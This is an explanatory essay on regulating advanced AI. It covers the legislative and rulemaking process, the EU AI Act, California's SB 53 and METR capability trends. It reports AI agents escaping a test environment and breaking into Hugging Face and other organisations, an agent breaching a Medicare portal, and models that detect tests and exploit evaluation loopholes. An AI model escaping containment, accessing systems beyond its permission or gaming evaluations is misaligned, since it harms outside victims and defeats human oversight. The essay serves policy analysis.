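# How democratic governments can regulate advanced AI as superintelligence approaches

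## What does it mean to put advanced AI under law?

Putting advanced AI under law means that governments use statutes, agency rules, inspections and penalties to control how companies build, test and use the most capable AI systems. Most of those companies are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the US Congress's choices matter more than any other legislature's. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Australia and other democracies are also writing or planning rules, often for the same few companies.

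So far AI companies have mostly set their own limits. In 2025 twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and limit severe risks from their models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, found that most risk management was still voluntary and that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. A company can rewrite its own framework when it becomes inconvenient. Putting advanced AI under law means at least that a company is bound by rules even if it disagrees with them, and that somebody outside the company decides whether it has complied.

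Two incidents in 2026 made lawmakers more interested in putting advanced AI under law. Both involved AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into the July incident, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models, according to WGAU's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The Australian government now plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's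 Medicare breach* (2026).

### Frontier models and two kinds of superintelligence

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and analysing data, whereas a chess program can only play chess. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so this year's frontier model may be next year's cheap product. This makes the term hard to use in a statute, because companies would have to guess whether "most capable" included their models. Laws usually rely instead on the amount of computation used to train the model (10^26 arithmetic operations is a common figure), the size of the developer, or both. Officials can check these before anyone has tested the model, but they may not be good measures of how dangerous it is.

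Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) places it a step beyond "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that equals human reasoning, and treats both as theoretical. The boundary is unclear even among people who use the word this way. The proposed ban would cover AI that exceeds human cognition across domains and AI capable of destroying humanity. A system whose only skill is lethal might fit the second description without coming close to the first.

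The US government now uses almost the same word for something far broader. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Under it, federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they would have written "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in new letters, websites, reports and policy papers. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), explains that the new term has the old legal definition: roughly, any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. A spam filter qualifies. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old word. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition of SI for Congress to enact. (Technology executives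 signed a separate accord on the day of the order, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.)

The official term and the technical one now mean different things. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey warns organisations that they will have to manage two vocabularies, which may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others. Anyone following the politics could be misled more seriously, because a federal paper on "SI safety" could be about software that sorts benefit claims, while a bill to ban "superintelligence" is about machines that outthink everybody. The debate over how to regulate AI as it approaches superintelligence concerns only the technical meaning.

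### From a statute to a courtroom

The renaming order is an executive order, not a statute. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, while an executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. Each order cites the authority under which the president makes it, as Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* page notes, and that authority must already exist in the Constitution or a statute. The White House's June 2026 order on the security of advanced models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, leaves agencies' legal authority unchanged. A president can therefore redirect an agency quickly, but a new duty on a private company generally needs a basis in statute.

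One such duty is reporting security breaches. OpenAI revealed the June breach of the Medicare portal only in September, and Australia may now require AI companies to report breaches by their products, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Suppose the US Congress wanted the same requirement.

Congress would first pass a statute, which the president would sign. The statute would require developers of frontier models to report serious breaches "promptly" to a named agency, require the agency to settle the details, and set a maximum fine for failing to report. This is the least predictable step. It may take months after a shock or years in ordinary times, or it may never happen. It also gives the later steps most of their legitimacy, because legislators whom voters can remove have publicly voted for the duty to report.

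The agency then has to decide what the statute's words mean, such as whether a breach is serious if an AI agent only read a file, or whether "promptly" means one day or fifteen. In the United States, the agency normally does this through rulemaking. It publishes a draft rule, takes comments from anyone for a period of usually 30 to 60 days, responds to the main objections and publishes a final rule. A contested rule usually takes more than a year. The agency's staff are not elected, so their authority comes from the statute, and rulemaking requires them to give reasons to the people the rule will affect.

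A developer can't report a breach that it never noticed, so a technical standard has to specify what records an agent's activity must leave and how long the developer must keep them. In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal body, develops AI standards with companies and researchers. These standards are voluntary unless a rule or contract makes them binding. A first version can take years, though the experts can revise it later without going back to Congress. Standards add technical competence, but they have little democratic legitimacy because few voters could name anyone who worked on them and the regulated companies employ many of the people who understand the subject.

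Agency inspectors, or private auditors the agency has approved, then have to compare a developer's records with its reports, because otherwise the public has only the company's word. Each visit takes days or weeks, and visits have to be repeated. If the inspectors find an unreported breach, the agency notifies the company, hears its answer, and imposes a fine or asks a court to impose one. That usually takes months, and much of that time is meant to give the company a chance to reply.

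A company may sue as soon as the final rule appears, arguing that the agency exceeded the statute or skipped a required step, or it may wait and contest a fine. Either case can take years, and a judge may suspend the rule in the meantime. But court review also makes an agency that has overreached defend itself before someone it does not control. Other democracies have much the same steps under different names. In the United Kingdom, for instance, ministers make many of the detailed rules as secondary legislation.

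On these timings, it would not be unusual for three years to pass between the introduction of the bill and the first fine, even though the duty is only to send an email. By contrast, Trump signed the renaming order a week after floating the new name at the United Nations. The only consultation the order cites is a poll on Truth Social, his social network, in which some 50,000 followers voted and about two thirds preferred "super intelligence" to "superior intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The name itself matters little, but the comparison gives a fair idea of how long the intermediate steps take and what is lost without them.

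### Where in a model's life the law applies

Lawmakers also have to choose when a duty applies. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, defines its field as covering the research, development, deployment and use of AI systems. A statute can impose duties at five points: training, internal use, release, deployment, and after harm occurs.

Training is the long computation that produces the model. At this stage, a government can ask firms for notice or safety plans, or limit the computation itself. The bill to ban superintelligence, for example, would require firms to submit plans to a new federal department before development. Intervening at this stage leaves more room to prevent harm than intervening later, but regulators have less information because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

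Most people would expect a safety check before release, when a developer lets outsiders use the model, as there is for medicines. Such a check depends on tests that work. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before deployment has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. Release can also be irreversible, because if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can keep a copy and no authority can recall it.

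When a developer keeps a model's weights and sells access to it, a government can still regulate the model during deployment, while customers are using it, by requiring monitoring and reports or ordering the developer to restrict the service. A July 2026 House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

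Liability is the main legal instrument after harm has happened, and there is already some law to use. In September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident under California's computer-access law. The group wants an injunction against further unauthorised access rather than money, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". At a Senate hearing the next day, described by Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm listed negligence, product liability, and laws against unfair or deceptive practices as other routes. He expected "a lot of confusing case law" from them. Criminal statutes fit worst, since they traditionally depend on proof of human intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when an agent acts on its own. Ohm suggested that lawmakers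 consider strict liability, under which the victim need not prove fault, where agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The prospect of paying damages can make a company more careful beforehand, but it does less to prevent harms so large that no company could pay for them.

That leaves internal use, which lawmakers can easily overlook because there is no product yet. Developers test and use new models internally before selling them, and the leading developers have models stronger than any they have released. A law that applies only from release does not cover those models. The Hugging Face incident is the clearest argument for covering them, because it began in OpenAI's own testing and the victim was a different company.

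The second reason is more of a forecast. A developer can use its best model to help design the next one. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told the senators that leading laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described companies putting "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs". If they are even roughly right, some of the most consequential uses of AI will happen inside a few firms, before any release and with less human supervision than now. Outsiders would have trouble finding out. Liu reports that Senator Andy Kim worried at the same hearing that, even today, many incidents involving AI agents may never become public. Hobbhahn therefore asked for independent evaluation throughout development, which would give outsiders access well before launch.

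### Two tests

Any measure for governing advanced AI has to be judged on whether it acts in time and whether the public can hold those who wield it to account.

A measure acts in time if it takes effect before the harm it is meant to prevent. A reporting duty that starts in 2029 is no use for a breach in 2027, however well drafted. Acting in time is not quite the same as acting early, though. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities grow quickly while evidence about risks comes in slowly, so a government that moves too soon may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

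Everyone who gains power under the measure has to be accountable for using it, including ministers, agency staff, private auditors and the companies themselves. Voters need to be able to learn who decided what, and why. Courts need to be able to overturn those decisions, and the legislature needs to be able to take the power back. A president who could halt any model immediately, on secret evidence and with no appeal, would have effective control over AI but would not be accountable. An agency that consulted the public for six years before ruling on a model would be accountable, but its ruling would have no effect if the developer had already replaced that model.

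## Why does AI law arrive late?

Law tends to change more slowly than the technology it governs, a gap legal scholars call the pacing problem. Much of the writing on it goes back to Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. He argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) that technology was speeding up while the institutions that might oversee it were, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures were often gridlocked, regulation had become rigid, and court cases dragged on. As a result, increasingly outdated rules governed some problems, and others had no meaningful oversight.

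General law applies to a new technology from the first day, as the computer-access law did in the suit over the Hugging Face incident, so "nobody" is a bit strong for AI. But part of the gap comes from what regulators are assigned to cover and has little to do with speed. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Marchant observed that regulators traditionally looked at safety and efficacy, while new technologies also raise questions about privacy and autonomy that fall outside their remit. US regulators were set up to oversee particular products and industries, such as drugs, cars and banks, and none clearly had the job of overseeing frontier models when they appeared.

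### Why governments can't simply start earlier

Starting sooner is a hard fix for slow law, for reasons David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, it is easy to steer because few people depend on it, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time everyone can see the effects, the technology is expensive and difficult to change. This is called the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples was the motor car. A British royal commission in the 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. A law based on that finding would have missed exhaust fumes, and by the time people worried about fumes, whole cities had grown up around the car.

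AI fits this pattern only partly. People have come to depend on it very quickly. At the start of 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. But developers replace their models every few months, which gives legislators repeated chances to set conditions for the next one. In *The Moral Check*, Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026) see this turnover as part of the problem, because developers have moved on several generations by the time anyone formally identifies a failure. Legislators can still reach the next generation with a rule about how developers test their models, though probably not with a rule about one model's particular flaw.

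The evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe resembles Collingridge's, in which a government that waits at least learns what it is dealing with. The AI dilemma is worse because a government may wait and still not know. By the time the evidence comes in, it often concerns models that are no longer the best ones.

Their own findings were soon out of date. In February 2026 they reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By May, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated set of measurements by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, carried a warning that its results were unreliable for tasks that take a person more than 16 hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's headline measure requires success only half the time. Still, a legislator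 who relied on the February figure in June would have had a poor idea of what the newest models could do.

### How long lawmaking takes

The European Union's AI Act, a broad law that bans some uses of AI and sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, is the best case for measuring the delay because it has gone through nearly every stage. The European Commission published a white paper in February 2020 and proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The bans began to apply in February 2025, and the duties on developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce those duties began on 2 August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal.

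Other parts will take longer. The Act's duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. One reason was that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. This is not unusually slow for the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, took six years and four months from proposal to application.

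In the United States, rulemaking alone can take that long. In a 2009 study, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 16 rules had taken about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. In a 2012 study, it found that workplace safety standards had taken more than seven years on average. These are not random samples of all federal rules, and routine ones go faster. But rules for frontier models would be technical and contested, so they would probably resemble the rules in these studies more than routine ones.

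A typical duration is harder to give for a US statute, because most bills never become law and an average over those that do would make Congress look faster than it is. Members of recent Congresses have introduced well over ten thousand bills in each two-year term, and a few hundred have become law. A narrow bill with broad support can take about a year. Senators introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and the president signed it in May 2025. It requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave them another year to set up a removal process. A bill has to start again if Congress hasn't passed it by the end of the term, which for the current AI bills is early January 2027.

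### What 18 months means for AI

A delay matters more when the technology changes more in the meantime. If some measure of capability doubles at a steady rate, the number of doublings is the length of the delay divided by the doubling time, and the measure grows by a factor of 2 raised to that number.

One example is the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. It would create federal safety requirements for frontier models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) rate it the strongest of three serious bills, but they consider time its biggest problem because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

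The most widely used measure of this kind is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time humans took. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the agent can do, not the time the agent spends on them, which is usually much shorter.

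In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of about 4.3 months for the period since 2023. At that rate, the horizon grows roughly 18-fold in 18 months. Suppose the best model could do one-day tasks half the time when the president signed the SAFE AI Act. When most of the Act's duties began 18 months later, the best model at that point would be able to do tasks that take a person about 18 working days, again half the time. With a doubling time of seven months, the growth over the same period would be about sixfold, and with three months it would be 64-fold.

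A shorter doubling time is quite possible. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes an outside analysis that found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. If this acceleration carries over to time horizons, assuming a constant doubling time of 4.3 months underestimates how fast they will grow.

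The doubling time itself is fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. If the doubling time is 4.3 months, a 10% change in either direction means the time horizon would grow between about 14-fold and 25-fold over 18 months. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because one plausible kind of error in the human times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis also couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the doubling time could be wrong too.

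It is less clear what a legislator can conclude from the measure. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most real work is messier and depends on knowing the people and the project. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models, also have the weakest human data. In the January task set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and had estimated the rest. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, also describes these capabilities as "getting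 harder to measure".

The most serious challenge to the calculation comes from data on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. The calculation uses only the growth rate, so a constant gap wouldn't affect it. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. This is only four months of data from one company, but if it is typical, useful work would grow much less than 18-fold in 18 months.

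The 18-fold figure is a rough estimate of growth in the length of tidy software tasks that models can complete, and it doesn't mean the models would be 18 times as dangerous. Some dangers appear when a model crosses a threshold, such as being able to break into a well-defended network without help, and a single doubling might be enough to cross it. But even at the slower seven-month rate, the models in use when the SAFE AI Act's main duties began would probably be very different from the ones its drafters had in mind.

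### Where the time goes

Somebody has to draft a law, a legislature has to pass it, and it then has to take effect. A government can be quick at one of these steps and very slow at another, but people who argue that legislatures can't keep up with AI often treat the delay as one thing. The table compares two finished laws with two of the AI bills in Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US response to the 2008 financial crisis, is there as an example of a complicated regulatory statute. For Dodd-Frank, the last column follows the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit.

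| Law or bill | Drafting | Passage | Taking effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 14 months from white paper to proposal | 39 months from proposal to entry into force | 24 months until the Commission could enforce duties on general-purpose models |
| Dodd-Frank Act | 15 months from the collapse of Lehman Brothers to the bill | 8 months | 60 months until most banks had to comply with the Volcker rule |
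| FRONTIER Act | 7 weeks from discussion draft to bill | Not passed by early December 2026, 19 weeks after introduction | – |
| SAFE AI Act | 2 weeks from outline to discussion draft | Not yet introduced | 18 months for most measures, under the draft |

Drafting is not the main obstacle for the AI bills. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on 4 June that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. On 23 July, seven weeks later, they and four colleagues introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, which covers transparency, audits, incident reports and emergency orders. Seven weeks understates the full drafting time, since the sponsors started from a 269-page text that must have taken much longer to write. But they did revise it in that time. For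 example, they cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and added a power to suspend a dangerous model.

Legislatures can also pass laws quickly. Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act in a single day in March 1933. The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened surveillance powers after the September 11 attacks, went from introduction to signature in three days in October 2001. The UK Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020. A legislature that agrees there is an emergency can act faster than any AI company releases models. Without that agreement, a bill can wait indefinitely, and lobbying and party conflict matter more than the number of procedural steps.

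These emergency laws are not a very good model for regulating AI, though. Officials had much of the text ready beforehand. The British government had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic, and the US Justice Department had wanted several of the PATRIOT Act's powers for years. The laws also mostly gave powers to governments that already had the staff to use them. A law that requires companies to meet safety standards needs people to write the standards and check compliance, and there may be nobody to do either when it passes. In the Dodd-Frank example, nearly three quarters of the total delay came after the president signed the law.

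The SAFE AI Act draft makes the same division. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Secretary of Commerce would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halting orders, while most other measures would wait. That makes the 18 months less alarming, because the government could stop a model it knew to be dangerous. But if the duties to test models and report incidents are among the measures that wait, the secretary would have to decide on halting orders with little more information than the government has today.

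Congress may not be able to just delete the waiting period, either. The bill would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, which would have to hire specialists and set safety standards. If it set the standards by ordinary rulemaking, 18 months would be less than half the average time that the Government Accountability Office found in 2009. The regulator might miss a shorter deadline, or the deadline might be postponed, as the Commission proposed for high-risk systems.

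### The case for taking longer

Some of the delay is useful. In an article on the pacing problem, the American Academy of Actuaries points out that regulators who rush to write rules for a new technology may waste their effort if it fizzles out, and may regulate too much or too little because they don't yet understand it. Frontier AI is now unlikely to fizzle out, but the risk of regulating it too much or too little remains. The pacing problem makes that risk worse, because whatever makes a legislature slow to pass a law also makes it slow to fix one.

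The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and contained no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the Parliament and the member states were still working on the text, and they added a chapter on such models before the final agreement. If they had finished in a year, the law would have overlooked the most important AI systems of the decade, and the EU would have had to amend it. The slow process produced a better law in this case, but partly by luck, because it would also have missed ChatGPT if OpenAI had released it two years later.

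Haste can also produce law that doesn't survive in court. In July 2014, after the EU's highest court had struck down the legal basis for retaining communications data, the UK government introduced a new bill to allow it, and Parliament passed the bill within four days. A year later the High Court ruled that the law's central provision was unlawful. More time might not have fixed a provision that ministers were determined to have, but four days gave critics little chance to find the problem and persuade anyone.

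Deliberation can catch errors without taking years, however. The June draft of the Great American AI Act covered developers based on their revenue alone, so a company with billions from investors but no revenue could have trained frontier models without owing any of the main duties. Outside readers objected, and seven weeks later the FRONTIER Act closed the gap by applying its basic duties to anyone who trains a model above a compute threshold. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also published an outline before their text. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Don Beyer asked experts for further comments and said he wanted Congress to "tackle AI safety swiftly" and to get it right. The seven-week fix suggests that Congress can do both, at least while a bill is still a draft. Waiting months for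 a vote on a finished bill catches few errors, because nobody is revising it.

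## What do the AI laws already in force require?

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 currently place the strictest requirements on frontier developers. New York and Illinois have passed statutes similar to California's that take effect on 1 January 2027. South Korea and Japan have national AI laws that require less of developers, and the United Kingdom relies on older laws and voluntary testing. These laws mostly require developers to assess risks, publish or file their findings, and report some incidents. None of them requires a company to get permission before releasing a frontier model.

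### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Companies have extra duties for the most capable models, which the Act says have "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold in US laws. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the dangers.

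*Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers in the upper tier to test their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders.

The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. Much of the detail is in a code of practice that independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025. Companies don't have to sign the code, but those that don't must convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, at least until the EU has a technical standard. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI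 signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter is fairly demanding. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from Apollo Research, points out that signatories agree to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life and to continue developing the model only if the risk is acceptable. They must also tell the Commission in general terms how they plan to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to develop it. Each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk but now has to defend them to a regulator.

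Until August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office could only ask companies to cooperate. The Next Web reported that Anthropic agreed in June to share its Mythos model with the EU, but only after months of requests. The Commission can now demand documents and test a model itself. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can get as much access as the developer's own employees, including to the model's weights and the machines that host it. The Commission can also make the developer stop logging what the evaluators do. If it appoints outside experts, it must consider their recent contracts with AI companies.

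If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. Article 93 also lets the Commission restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it has preliminary grounds to think the developer broke the Act and there is a risk of serious damage.

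The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. *Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a company for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, withholding information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. The Commission first shows the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

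So the Act does reasonably well on accountability, at least for decisions about fines. It is less clear that the Commission can act in time. Before the new powers began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A panel of 60 independent experts can help them, but those experts have other jobs. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). An order to withdraw a model applies only to the European market, so a company could keep using the same model in its San Francisco offices.

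The Commission's proposed delay to the Act's separate duties on high-risk systems became law in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the regulation that enacted it.

### Does the EU Act cover a developer's own tests?

The Commission's first big case may depend on an exemption for research. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

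Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes the first reported use of the new powers, in which the Commission sent several unnamed developers formal requests for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the hacks. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

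The companies' best defence is probably that both incidents happened during testing. Article 2(8) of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On this reading, a developer has no duties under the Act for an unreleased model in a laboratory test, whatever the model does.

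The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Article 55 gives this view some support because it requires developers to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. The exclusion for work before release is hard to apply if the agents were running on a model that OpenAI or Anthropic already sold in Europe, but the companies have a much stronger case if the model was still unreleased.

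Article 2(8) also says the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but I don't expect this to decide the case, even though the tests had real victims. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and an agent that escapes from a simulated environment doesn't fit that definition very well.

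Pistillo, writing before the incidents, argues that the Act applies once a company puts a model to use internally, unless the model's only purpose is scientific research. Testing before that point is probably exempt, so the Act would cover a model that writes the company's software but not the same model in an earlier security test. Some of the legal routes he examines depend on use "in the Union", which is a problem when most of the developers' staff are in the United States. Another would reach further because it depends on whether people in the EU use what the system produces. The European Commission's *General FAQ* indicates that internal use can bring duties if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

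If the companies' reading prevails, the law with the largest fines won't cover the stage at which both incidents began. The Commission's reading would give officials some say over how laboratories run their experiments. The EU's legislators wanted to avoid that, and wrote in the preamble that the Act should respect freedom of science.

### California's SB 53 and the bill it replaced

SB 53 expressly requires a large developer to explain how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, even if it never sells them. In most other respects, SB 53 is a weaker version of SB 1047, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

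SB 1047 would have required developers to have a safety protocol before they began training a model, be able to shut it down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state board to oversee developers. Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading (Bennett, 2025, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*). He then convened a group of experts, who recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies would disclose how they manage risk and the government would check.

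Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It kept the written protocol, now called a framework, and made developers publish it. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the ban on dangerous releases and the new board. A committee tried to restore audits, starting in 2030, but the final law left them out, as the law firm Steptoe notes. The law also doesn't create new liability for harm that AI systems cause.

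California's frontier AI law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and has extra requirements for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) gives both thresholds. All covered developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

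A developer's framework is therefore no longer just a promise. The company can still change it, but it has to publish the new version and give its reasons. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, contrasts California's public disclosures with the more detailed ones that developers give privately to officials in the EU.

The rule on reporting incidents has worked less well. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This follows fairly directly from the law's definitions. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it includes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A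 model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception, and the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The July 2025 draft was broader. Bennett's analysis shows that it also counted a loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", and a break-in at another company could well have qualified. Legislators removed those words before passing the bill in September. SB 1047 might also have covered the attack, since it would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener now says Newsom was wrong to reject the stricter bill. A month after the attack, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that even OpenAI had asked the state to amend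 SB 53 to expand its safeguards.

The gap is serious for SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Legislators need to know about break-ins that injure nobody, because they can still act before something worse happens. The report recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

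Whistleblowers could fill some of the gap, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments also narrowed their protections. The July draft protected employees and contractors generally, while the final law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while doing other work may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

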